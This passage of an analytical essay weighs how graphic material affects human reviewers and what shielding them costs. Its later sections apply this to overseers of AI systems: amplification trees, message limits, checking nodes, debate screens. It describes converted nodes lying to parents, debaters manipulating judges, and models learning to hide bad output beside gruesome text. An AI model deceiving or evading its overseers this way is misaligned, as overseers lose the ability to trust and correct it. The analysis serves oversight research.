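Softer wording also slowed people from about 330 comments an hour to 230, perhaps because they had to work out what the writer had said. Park and colleagues suggest that the extra time with each comment may have canceled the benefit of milder language. If an employer kept the old quota, reviewers would have to rush, and they would first give up the extra care that may have raised recall.

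People who saw altered comments rated the hate speech 3.6 or 3.7 out of 5 for severity on average, compared with 3.9 for people who saw the originals. If the reviewer's job is to rate how severe a comment is, a lower score for the same comment is an error, even if it suggests that the alteration protected the reviewer's well-being. Adding more reviewers who use the same tool wouldn't correct that error.

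The experiment also used carefully prepared text. An AI model wrote ten versions of each comment, and the researchers picked the three that best preserved the meaning. A company would have to find targets and reword insults automatically, thousands of times a day, and some of the results would be misleading.

### Feeling protected

Three-quarters of the people who saw softened wording agreed that it protected their mental well-being, but their mood fell as much as anyone else's. In the second Flinders experiment, 68% of those who chose grayscale and 51% of those who chose blur said it made the images less powerful. An employer who asked staff whether such tools helped would get mostly positive answers.

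The impressions and the questionnaires could both be accurate if they concern different things. A reviewer may find each comment milder and still finish the session just as tired. She also can't know how she would have felt without the tool, so she has to compare her experience with a guess.

Some of the benefits people described might not appear in a mood score. Participants in the *HateBuffer* study said altered comments were less likely to draw them into the writers' opinions. One person who read the originals began to wonder whether some baseball players had done something wrong. If reading hate speech increases prejudice, as Soral and colleagues concluded, a tool that prevented this could keep reviewers accurate for longer. Researchers could test this by measuring prejudice before and after several weeks of work, with and without the tool.

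### Descriptions in place of pictures

Replacing the picture with words shields the reviewer more thoroughly. An AI model could write "a man's hand with two fingers missing, beside a handwritten threat", and the reviewer could judge the file from that. Das and colleagues mention reports that some Facebook moderators could already decide certain cases from the accompanying text alone. However, none of these experiments compared descriptions with the images they replace.

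The main risk is that the description leaves out the detail that matters. Suppose a reviewer gets 10% of ordinary items wrong and disturbing pictures raise this to 14%. A description brings her back to 10%, except that in a share $s$ of cases it omits the decisive detail and she has to guess between two answers. Her error rate is then

$$0.10(1-s) + 0.50s = 0.10 + 0.40s$$

The description improves her accuracy only if it omits the decisive detail in fewer than 10% of cases. If an omission always leads her to the wrong answer, that limit drops to about 4%. Having five reviewers read the same description wouldn't help, because all five would lack the same detail.

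How often an omission matters depends on the question. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Decision | Detail it may depend on | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the man on the ground dead or asleep? | Wounds, face, posture | Blur |
| Is the dark puddle blood? | Color | Grayscale |
| Is this comment hate speech or fair criticism? | Whom it is about | Covering the target |
| Is this reply too crude for a teenager? | The exact words | Softer wording |
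| Where does the child in this picture live? | A school badge or street sign | Blur over the whole picture |

Participants in the *HateBuffer* study had trouble judging comments whose targets were hidden. Calling someone "incompetent" may be a fair opinion about a politician but an insult when aimed at an ethnic group. Slurs were also a problem because the slur was often the word that named the target, so it was hidden too. When participants reviewed their decisions, some wanted to delete comments they had kept.

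Letting reviewers reveal the original solves this only if they do so when they need to. One participant in the *HateBuffer* study avoided the originals as much as possible and revealed an offensive phrase only twice in 100 comments. Others checked nearly everything, which kept them informed but removed most of the protection. For the child's picture, it is better to blur only the child and leave the room sharp, since an investigator looking for a school badge on the wall doesn't need to see the abuse again.

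## Do warnings, breaks, training and counseling protect reviewers?

Employers can also leave the material unaltered and try to protect reviewers through measures ranging from careful hiring to counseling offered years later. Researchers have mostly judged these measures by how reviewers feel, so there is much less evidence about how they affect reviewers' accuracy.

### Hiring people who can cope

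If an employer could predict which applicants the work would harm, it could steer them to other jobs. The outsourcing company TaskUs has a 75-item questionnaire for this, CARES, in which applicants rate statements such as "I get distracted by my thoughts". *Assessment of predictive validity of the Cognitive Adaptability and Resiliency Employment Screener* (de Villa, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) followed 336 moderators in the Philippines who had completed CARES when they applied. Rumination, the tendency to dwell on upsetting things, was the best predictor of later trouble. Moderators who scored one standard deviation higher on rumination later reported 0.24 standard deviations more secondary traumatic stress and 0.31 more burnout.

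That is too weak to sort applicants well. Suppose TaskUs rejected the fifth of applicants who ruminate most. If scores follow bell curves, this would keep out only about a third of the people who would have been in the most stressed tenth of the workforce, and about five out of six rejected applicants would not have been in that group.

The link could be stronger among applicants in general, since the study covered only people TaskUs hired. But TaskUs had told these applicants that taking part wouldn't affect their chances of being hired. If applicants knew that the questionnaire decided who got the job, they would have a reason to hide their worries, which would make the questionnaire less useful.

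The study didn't measure job performance. Hiring only people who rarely get angry could also make a team too lenient, since Pillai's participants became more lenient as their anger faded.

### Warnings

A warning could help a reviewer brace herself for a disturbing item or let her pass it to someone else. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, pooled 12 studies and found little evidence that warnings do either. The numbers of studies in the table come from *Caution*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science (APS). The effects come from Life in Mind's identically titled summary of an earlier version of the paper.

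| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning (*d*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before viewing | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Distress after viewing | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoiding the material | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Understanding a text | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

The interval for the effect of warnings on distress is narrow enough to rule out even a small average benefit. However, The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings* points out that most of the studies lasted a single session, so they can't show what happens to someone who sees warnings all day for months.

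Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) describes a study in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week. Nearly 90% of those who saw a trigger warning still viewed the material, and they said they did so out of curiosity. People with more symptoms of PTSD, anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid it. An employer who lets reviewers skip items therefore can't count on the most vulnerable reviewers to do so.

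A vague warning may be worse than none. *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026) describes an experiment in which 143 adults watched a 12-minute film of violence and a fatal car crash. One group first read a detailed warning about the violence and the reactions it might cause. Another read only that the film might be distressing, and a third saw just an age restriction. Neither warning reduced anxiety. Over the next three days, people who read the vague warning had more intrusions than those who read the detailed one, and the age-restriction group showed no such increase.

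*How to Design a Trigger Warning* (Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this and a second study that warnings help most when they specify the content and the likely reactions. In the film experiment, though, the detailed warning did better than the vague one but not clearly better than no warning. The experiment had fewer than 50 people per group, so the result needs repeating. Still, it supports the crowdworkers' request for specific warnings over the task designers' view that a keyword was enough.

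In the meta-analysis, warnings didn't change comprehension, the measured outcome most similar to accuracy. But in a review queue, a warning label such as "graphic violence" shows the reviewer how the software classified the item, so she may agree without looking closely and repeat the software's mistakes. Describing the whole job before she accepts it avoids this problem and still lets her refuse.

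### Limits on exposure

Reducing how much distressing content each reviewer sees is the most direct protection, but someone else usually has to review the rest. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who saw distressing content daily scored 4.7 points higher on the CORE-10, a measure of psychological distress, than those who saw it less than monthly or never. Moderators who saw it weekly or monthly scored only about 0.2 points higher than that same group.

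If exposure causes these differences, it is better for several people to see disturbing material occasionally than for one person to see it every day. Suppose a team of five gets one disturbing item each working day. Giving every item to one moderator would raise her score by 4.7 points and the team's average by 0.9. If each moderator took one item a week, everyone's score would rise by about 0.2.

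Spence and DeMarco recommend rotating content types and requiring breaks, and write that these measures have reduced distress in similar jobs. Their only source for this is a 2019 work by Newton, apparently the journalist Casey Newton, who has reported on moderators' working conditions. A journalist's report may be a good reason to try rotation, but it doesn't test whether rotation reduces distress.

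Rotation could also make moderators somewhat less accurate. A moderator who moves from terrorism to bullying has to switch to another set of rules, and stress seems to make switching harder. Her threshold for judging an item harmful may also shift each time the share of harmful items in her queue changes.

### Breaks

Stefania Pifer, a psychologist who advises technology companies, complains that some employers provide yoga and counselors to moderators who can't leave their desks when they need to (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021, *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators*).

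How people spend their breaks may also matter. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* describes a study in which moderators looked at cute or awe-inspiring pictures during their breaks. Those with at least two years' experience reported more stress. The researchers attributed this to compassion fatigue, a reduced ability to empathize after long exposure. The moderators may also have wanted a rest from looking at pictures.

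To protect accuracy, a break would have to cover the time when judgment is worst. Working memory seems to dip twice after stress. A 15-minute break would cover the first dip, but the reviewer would be back at work when the second starts, after about 25 minutes. An hour might cover both, but that is an eighth of a shift for one disturbing item, which seems excessive given how small the effects were in experiments with violent films.

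A cheaper option would be to change the order of the review queue. Stress mainly affects performance on demanding tasks, so software could send a reviewer simple items after a disturbing one and save the difficult policy questions for later. Alternatively, it could hold the worst items until the end of the shift. Holding them would protect her accuracy on everything else, but she would go home with the images fresh in her mind. Nobody appears to have tested either arrangement.

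### Playing Tetris after a shock

Intrusions are mostly visual, and people can hold only a limited amount of visual material in mind at once. The psychologist Emily Holmes and her colleagues have used this to develop a treatment based on the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling blocks together. *A guided single session intervention to reduce intrusive memories of work-related trauma* describes the procedure:

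1. The person briefly brings to mind the moment of the event that keeps coming back.
2. She plays Tetris for about 20 minutes, and imagines rotating the upcoming blocks before she places them.

Tetris should compete with the image for visual working memory. In the first six hours or so, while the brain is still storing the memory, this may weaken the part that later returns as an intrusion. Researchers have also tried the procedure on older memories. *A summary review of the development of using a brief imagery-competing task* cautions that playing Tetris alone shouldn't be expected to work, so an employer who only provides video games in the break room isn't providing the treatment. The review also reports that verbal tasks have had inconsistent effects and sometimes increased intrusions.

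Early laboratory experiments found large reductions, of 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations, in the number of intrusions. Badawi, Steel and Berle (2022), in *Visuospatial Working Memory Tasks May Not Reduce the Intensity or Distress*, tested whether the remaining intrusions were also milder. Volunteers watched footage of death and injury, then returned four hours later and saw a still picture from each clip. They then spent 12 minutes either playing Tetris, repeating sequences of flashing squares or sitting in silence. For a week, an app prompted them three times a day to report their intrusions.

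Badawi and her colleagues had already reported fewer intrusions after Tetris in this experiment, but the intrusions were just as upsetting. Average distress was 2.3 out of 10 after Tetris and 2.4 after silence. With so little distress to reduce and about 36 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The treatment could still be useful, because the number of interruptions may matter more for a reviewer's accuracy than how unpleasant each one is.

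Asselbergs, Sijbrandij and colleagues (2018), in *Development and testing of TraumaGameplay*, found that their own game, in which players steer a paper plane around clouds, did not significantly reduce intrusive memories of a distressing film. In their first experiment, with 92 students, people averaged 3.7 intrusions in a week after playing the game, 3.4 after playing it while recalling the film and 3.9 after sitting quietly. A second experiment, with 120 students, also found no significant difference. The game may not have occupied visual working memory enough, because it lasted only about four and a half minutes and didn't require players to mentally rotate shapes. The experiments were also designed to detect only large effects.

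Trials with hospital staff are more relevant to reviewers because the staff were still working and could experience new traumatic events. Göransson, Ahmed Pihlgren and colleagues gave the treatment to 73 healthcare workers with intrusive memories from the COVID-19 pandemic, and a different task to 71 others. *A 20-minute game of Tetris reduced traumatic memories in pandemic frontline workers* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that the memories came back less often because of the treatment.

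The newest trial, *A digital imagery-competing task intervention for stopping intrusive memories*, recruited British healthcare workers who had at least three intrusive memories a week. They received the Tetris treatment, a music-listening task or their usual care, and those given a task didn't know whether it was the real treatment. Particle.news' *Tetris-Based Digital Therapy Cuts Trauma Flashbacks in NHS Staff, Study Finds* reports that 99 people took part. After four weeks, the Tetris group had a tenth as many intrusive memories as the other groups, and after six months 70% of the Tetris group had none.

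This is a remarkable result for such a short treatment, but only about 40 people would have received it, and the method's developers have been closely involved in testing it. *Playing Tetris reduces intrusive trauma memories, research finds* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) reports that Uppsala University developed the method with P1vital. *Reducing intrusive memories after trauma via an imagery-competing task intervention* (Iyadurai, Highfield and colleagues, 2023), an earlier trial with intensive care staff, lists a P1vital company among its authors' employers. A large trial by an independent team would be more convincing.

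Moderators in the survey by Gauthier and colleagues averaged about one work-related intrusion a day, so many of them would have qualified for these trials. But each session targets a particular memory, and a moderator may have dozens of them.

The trials measured intrusions but not mistakes at work. *A first remotely-delivered guided brief intervention to reduce intrusive memories* notes that intrusions can impair concentration, so fewer of them might mean fewer mistakes. If one intrusion a day spoils one judgment, as assumed earlier, removing nine-tenths of the intrusions would reduce an expert rater's extra errors from 5% to 0.5%. The session takes about 4% of one working day. For a moderator, the same reduction in intrusions would prevent at most about one mistake a day.

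Asselbergs and colleagues cite evidence that psychological debriefing, in which people talk through a disturbing event straight afterwards, may increase symptoms of PTSD. An employer therefore shouldn't require reviewers to describe a video in detail as soon as they have watched it.

### A wellness program without a comparison group

TaskUs also runs a training program that teaches its moderators skills such as calming the nervous system and switching attention. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed 311 participants, who attended during paid working time. Their secondary traumatic stress didn't rise significantly. Burnout increased slightly, by about 0.2 standard deviations, while resilience and satisfaction with helping others fell slightly.

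Every moderator in the study had access to the program, so the stable trauma scores can't show whether it protects moderators, though the paper interprets them as a sign that it does. The scores might have stayed stable without the program, or even improved. The paper also compares these moderators with more distressed moderators in earlier surveys, but those people worked elsewhere, and TaskUs screens its applicants.

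Only 131 of the 311 provided data at the last stage, when they had been in the job for an average of 13.6 months. They had started with an average trauma score of 20.2 on a scale from 10 to 50. The paper's averages imply that the other 180 had started at about 21.8, so they were somewhat worse off from the beginning. They may have left the company, joined too recently to reach the last stage or skipped the survey, but the data don't distinguish between these reasons. Among the 131, the score rose by about one point. The interval runs from roughly 0.7 points lower to 2.7 higher, so a moderate increase is possible.

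The finding on general stress is weaker still. Average scores rose from 12.0 out of 40 at the first stage to 15.1 at the last, or from the "low" range to the "moderate" one. The paper reports no significant change between consecutive stages. The first and last averages come from entirely different people, so the paper couldn't compare those stages, and the rise may not be real either.

All six authors worked for TaskUs, which has a commercial interest in showing that its moderators are safe. They were separate from the team that delivered the program, and they acknowledge that the study can't establish what caused the results. They also argue that withholding support from a control group would be unethical. That objection would be stronger if there were already good evidence that the program works. TaskUs could start the program a few months later at randomly chosen sites and provide ordinary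 counseling there in the meantime.

The study used only questionnaires about well-being. It didn't measure the accuracy of moderators' decisions, although an employer that audits those decisions could have compared accuracy before and after training.

### Counseling and ways of coping

About two-thirds of the moderators Spence and DeMarco surveyed used their company's well-being services at least occasionally. They had less secondary trauma than those who never used them, averaging 46.4 against 50.5 on a scale from 17 to 85. The two groups did not differ significantly in general distress or well-being, and an earlier survey by the same group of researchers had found no benefit on any of the three measures.

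These comparisons could understate the benefit of counseling, because people who feel worse have more reason to see a counselor. They could also overstate it if the most traumatized moderators avoid the service. A third of the moderators said the service made them more productive, but they might have meant that they worked faster, not that they made fewer mistakes.

Moderators' trust in the service was more strongly linked to how they felt. Almost a third had at least some concern about confidentiality, and they scored about five points higher for distress than the rest. The concern may be a result of their distress, since distressed people have more to hide. Still, it isn't unreasonable. Steiger and colleagues mention news reports of employers allegedly pressing counselors to share what moderators had told them. A reviewer who fears this might not admit that the work is affecting her judgment.

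Spence and DeMarco also asked how moderators coped. Moderators were less distressed if they did more problem-focused coping, which means acting on the cause of the stress, for example by planning what to do about it. Those who relied on avoidance, such as denial or alcohol, were more distressed. The paper links emotion-focused coping, which includes seeking comfort from others, to less distress in one passage and to more distress in another.

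The paper suggests training moderators to solve problems, which may well be worthwhile. But a moderator can only act on the cause of her stress, for example by asking for another queue or more time, if her employer lets her. People with that freedom might be less distressed for other reasons too. If so, training people who have no control over their work would achieve little.

### Pausing before a decision

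A short pause might improve a reviewer's judgment even if it didn't reduce her distress. In Doroc's study, students made worse decisions mainly when they were both stressed and rushed, so removing the time pressure should help. A pause would also let a reviewer check her first reaction against the written rule. Another intervention has improved judgment without reducing distress. Asking moderators about accuracy stopped repetition from making false headlines more believable to them.

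No study appears to have tested a pause with people reviewing disturbing material. The closest evidence is the *HateBuffer* experiment, in which softened wording slowed people down but did not reduce their mistakes, though they may not have used the extra time to reconsider their decisions.

A ten-second pause before each of 1,000 decisions would take up almost three hours of a shift, while pausing only before the ten most disturbing items would take less than two minutes. Software would have to choose those items, and reviewers would soon learn that a pause means the software has flagged the next item as disturbing. Adding pauses before some harmless items at random would make that signal less reliable.

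Employers would also have to adjust their targets so that pauses don't count against reviewers. Dropping the speed quota may not be enough, because some moderators have said that constant accuracy checks pressure them as much as a quota does.

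## What would it cost to shield the overseers of an AI system?

The designers of an amplification tree control what each node reads and passes on, so they can build protection into the tree. Researchers have proposed letting nodes decline questions, limiting messages between nodes to a short length, having a second node check the first one's reasoning, and screening questions before any node reads them. These researchers were mostly worried about arguments that change a node's goals, so their protections are less suited to graphic material.

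| Protection | Graphic material | Frightening argument | Changed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | Too late for the node that opened it | Works if the node keeps to the rule | A converted node may ignore the rule |
| Message limit | Stops it from spreading | Stops the argument from spreading, but not a bare threat | Lets through a false one-word answer |
| Checking node | Catches slips, but the checker sees the material too | The checker may be frightened as well | Works if the reasoning gives the change away |
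| Screening | Stops most of it | Stops the recognizable kinds | Misses arguments nobody has thought of |

### Declining a question

In this proposal, the exemplar follows a rulebook during training, and the model learns to follow it too. One rule might forbid open-ended computer searches for an answer, because a search can turn up manipulative text that no person would have written. Another might require the exemplar to reply that questions about politics or decision theory aren't safe to answer.

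Designers who use broad rules don't need to foresee each dangerous argument. A ban on decision theory would cover the proof about tortured copies even if nobody had imagined that proof. But a model may break the rule when something, such as a credible threat of torture, seems to justify it, since the exemplar may never have faced such a case in training.

Attackers can also exploit refusals. Someone who plants a malicious program could put a political manifesto at the top of the file, and every node that opens it would refuse to read further.

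Wei Dai objects that the rule withholds the tree's help where people need it most. Somebody has to answer political questions if moral and social progress is to keep pace with technology, and a tree that refuses them can't contribute. Questions of decision theory are also hard to avoid, because rivals and potential partners may force them on people by making threats or offering deals, and people would then have to respond without the tree's help.

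One reply is that politics is better left for later because people reason so badly about it. The tree would help build a second, more carefully designed AI system, which could then help with politics. This reply is weaker for decision theory, which researchers may need in order to design the second system at all. How much the rule reduces the tree's usefulness therefore depends on the tree's purpose. A tree that defends servers would lose little by refusing political questions, but one that advises a government on AI would lose much of its value.

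### How short is a safe message?

The suggestion that about six common English words is a safe length goes back to Paul Christiano through a post by William Saunders, though neither gives that figure. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano counts possible questions instead of words. He feels "pretty safe" assuming that 100 million ($10^8$) questions include none that would turn a careful overseer against the task, and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same of $10^{30}$. He isn't sure where between those numbers the danger begins.

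He got his lower number by thinking about how developers could test it. Ten people who each wrote a random question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year. If they tried a little to write dangerous ones, he suspects they would succeed 10 to 1,000 times as often as by chance, so their questions would be about as good a test as 20 million to two billion random ones. He would be surprised if they found one that worked. This is a plan for an experiment, so the numbers are still one researcher's intuition.

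*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) converts Christiano's range into lengths of 2 to 7 words if the writer can choose any words from a vocabulary of 10,000, or 10 to 38 words of typical English, which is much more predictable. Six words would be well within the safe end only if they were typical English. An attacker can choose words freely, and six freely chosen words allow $10^{24}$ messages, far above 100 million.

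The limit can apply to everything a node reads or only to messages between nodes. If it applies only to messages, the node that opens the extortion note still sees the photographs, although it can't pass them on. Limiting everything a node reads, which Saunders calls low-bandwidth oversight, removes almost all graphic material. At the safe end of Christiano's range, a node could look at about six gray pixels at a time. It could hand larger pieces of the file to other nodes but couldn't look at them itself.

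Neither version stops a node from lying. A converted node can mislead its parent with the single word "harmless".

Saunders describes several difficulties with the strict version:

- **Some tasks don't split into tiny pieces.** Christiano accepts that translation would get worse if no node could see a whole sentence. After enough splitting, the tree might not know French at all and could only recommend a dictionary.
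- **A natural way of splitting a task can be dangerous.** "What action does the user want me to take?" seems to divide neatly into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" But the tree would then pursue its own rough guess at the user's values, which might be wrong.
- **Nobody knows how to split up philosophy.** A person who sees a whole problem may reach a sensible decision without a theory of good decisions. Nodes that see only fragments would need somebody to work out an explicit method beforehand.
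- **People know things they can't put into words.** That knowledge is lost when no one sees the whole task.

Christiano's answer to the last problem is a game in which two debaters argue about a picture. One says the picture shows a cat because the animal has pointed ears, then defends that with simpler claims about lines and angles, until the judge has to look at only one pixel. Christiano played three rounds and thought the honest player could win quite easily. A commenter replied that this works only when people can explain the difference. Most people can tell two similar faces apart without being able to say how, so a tree of such claims might be enough to identify a cat but not the hostage.

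A small set of possible questions would help protect against distress, because developers could record the exemplar's answer to each one in advance and check the answers while everyone is calm. At 30 seconds a question, recording 100 million answers would take about 400 people one year. Saunders points out that the resulting table could replace the human, so a human under this limit can't do any task that many copies of the table, working together, couldn't do. He became more nervous about the whole approach after working through these problems.

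### Checking another node's reasoning

A checking node reads the record of another node's work and looks for signs that something has gone wrong. If it finds any, the tree discards the answer. Checking roughly doubles the computation, which could put a careful developer behind competitors who skip it.

Christiano has sketched a version with three checks and a majority vote. Voting helps against accidental failures, such as his example in *Universality and security amplification* of a copy that, one day in a million, feels an urge to watch the world burn. It doesn't help when the record contains an argument that would corrupt every checker.

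Showing the checker only the answer and a short summary would protect it, but if the node under suspicion writes the summary, it may leave out the problem. A checker modeled on a different person would probably be better, because someone who isn't upset by the hostage photographs could notice the hidden command that the exemplar missed.

### Screening questions before anyone reads them

William Saunders has also suggested having two AI systems argue before a human judge about whether a question is too manipulative for a node to read. This would protect the node, but the judge has to hear enough about the question to decide. And the debaters win by convincing the judge, which might be easiest to do through manipulation.

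Simpler screens sort items automatically and blur, reword or hide the suspicious ones. They suit graphic material best, because developers can collect examples of blood and injuries to train them on, but not examples of an argument that has never persuaded anyone before.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a safeguard that overrules people's suspect answers after they are given. In a debate between two AI systems, one argues that a claim is true and the other that it is false. Before the debate begins, developers freeze a copy of the second debater. This copy decides which human answers to set aside, up to a small share of the total, and the second debater can replace them with any others. The claim wins only if the case for it holds up with the replaced answers. If one question in a thousand were disturbing, a limit of 0.1% could be enough to remove every answer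 given in distress, but the overseer would still have read the questions.

The limit is hard to choose. In a reply to a reader of the AISI post, one of its writers explained that developers would raise it until the system stopped making progress, then lower it slightly. They would therefore set it by what keeps the system useful, which might not be enough to make it safe. The reader also worried that the human answers relevant to a narrow topic may be such a small share of the total that the second debater could overrule all of them, including the correct ones.

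### When does a screen prevent more mistakes than it causes?

Suppose that one item in 1,000 is disturbing enough to add 5 percentage points to a reviewer's chance of error on that item. Suppose also that a screen alters 90% of disturbing items and, by mistake, 2% of the rest. It alters about 21 items per 1,000, about 20 of them harmless. If alteration removes the distress completely, the screen prevents 0.045 errors per 1,000 items.

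But altering an item can itself cause mistakes. If it adds just 1 point of error, the screen causes about 0.21 errors, more than four times as many as it prevents. One point is a modest assumption, since the fixed medium blur that Das and colleagues tested lowered accuracy by more than 11 points, though a light blur may not lower it at all on easy images. Rewording is risky too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports an extreme case in which annotators' harm ratings for the same dangerous request differed by 100 points depending on its wording.

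Let $s$ be the share of items that are disturbing, $c$ the share of those that the screen catches, and $f$ the share of other items that it alters by mistake. If distress adds $d$ to the chance of error and alteration adds $a$, the screen reduces errors when

$$csd > a\,[cs + f(1-s)]$$

Any one of the changes in the table is enough to reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Errors prevented per 1,000 | Errors caused per 1,000 |
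|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.045 | 0.21 |
| Distress adds 25 points | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Distress also adds 5 points on each of the next four items | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| The screen wrongly alters only 0.3% of harmless items | 0.045 | 0.039 |
| One item in 100 is disturbing | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Mistakes on disturbing items count ten times as much | 0.45 | 0.29 |

An impairment of 25 points seems unlikely, given how small most effects were in experiments with violent films. A 5-point impairment that lasts for four more items is more plausible, because a moderator reviews four items in two minutes or less. An expert who spends hours on each task would have to stay impaired for a day or more to reach the same total.

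The share of disturbing items varies greatly between jobs, and it may be rising. In *Locating Risk*, Qian and colleagues write that as software takes over routine labeling, people increasingly get the complex and sensitive work. If the other numbers stay the same, the screen is worth using once more than about one item in 180 is disturbing. Reviewers of flagged conversations may well see a higher share than that, while raters of ordinary conversations probably see a lower one.

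The greater importance of disturbing items favors screening only if reviewers judge the altered versions more accurately than the originals. Suppose alteration hides details that matter and so adds 10 points of error on disturbing items, while adding 1 point on the rest. If mistakes on disturbing items count ten times as much, the screen prevents the equivalent of 0.45 errors and causes the equivalent of 1.1. Screening might likewise cause more harm than it prevents for an investigator looking for a child's location.

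### Can people trust an AI system that decides what they see?

In these calculations, the screen makes its mistakes at random. An AI screen's mistakes may not be random if training concentrates them where people are least likely to notice them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns of this problem in AI agents that do safety research. If the screen also resembles the model under review, both could treat the same harmful answer as fine. Training could also teach a model to put bad output next to gruesome text, if doing so reliably kept reviewers from reading the output closely.

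A screen that replaces items with descriptions also makes it harder for reviewers to use knowledge that the models lack. A reviewer might recognize a street or a local insult in the original that the description omits. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed earlier work that seemed to show simple oversight methods succeeding, and found that the evaluators' success probably depended partly on knowing things the models didn't. This advantage will shrink as models improve, but hiding the original would remove some of it now.

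*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, a 2026 study of red-teaming practitioners, found that using language models to evaluate harmful output had become standard, though most of the practitioners still trusted human judgment more. The practitioners also ran into restrictions when they sent harmful content to outside companies' models, so a small team may have trouble running a screen at all.

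Checking a random sample of the altered items against the originals would help show whether the screen hides anything important. In a million items, the example screen alters nearly 21,000, including 900 that are disturbing. Someone who checked 300 of the altered items would see only about 13 disturbing originals. If the screen had hidden something important in 1% of the altered items, she would have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If it had done so in only 20 of the 21,000, her chance would be 25%.

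Random checks are good at finding frequent screening errors but are likely to miss rare ones on the items that matter most. Developers would also have to sample the items that the screen left unchanged, and let reviewers request an original without giving a reason.

### Protecting workers for their own sake

An employer has a reason to shield reviewers even if disturbing material never affects their accuracy, just as a factory has a reason to give its workers masks even if the masks don't improve its products. *STEMTOX*, a meme dataset, limited each day's samples for this reason. Its guidelines describe the limit as a way to keep annotators "mentally safe" and don't claim that it improves the labels.

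Many employers do less. *Organization Matters* (2025) found that red teamers consistently felt their organizations did not acknowledge the psychological harm of the work. That harm was worst for people labeling graphic or pornographic images and video. Qian and colleagues add that crowdwork platforms still offer workers few built-in ways to anticipate or avoid upsetting tasks. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) warns that putting technical efficiency ahead of workers' welfare can widen the power gap between those who design AI systems and those who test them.

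Shielding one worker can expose another. A red teamer interviewed for *Organization Matters* described managers replacing men with women on a team that tested for AI pornography. Men who said they were uncomfortable moved to other work or left, until women were doing all of the testing. A manager who tracked only the men's complaints might have thought this solved the problem.

Concern for workers can also justify a screen that makes decisions slightly worse. In the original example, for every 1,000 items, the screen causes about 0.16 more errors than it prevents and spares reviewers 0.9 disturbing items, or roughly one extra error for every five or six disturbing items spared. An employer might accept this if the errors are mislabeled jokes, but not if they are missed threats to a child. In the second case, it could leave the items unaltered and protect its staff in other ways, such as sharing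 the worst items among more people and letting anyone transfer without losing pay.
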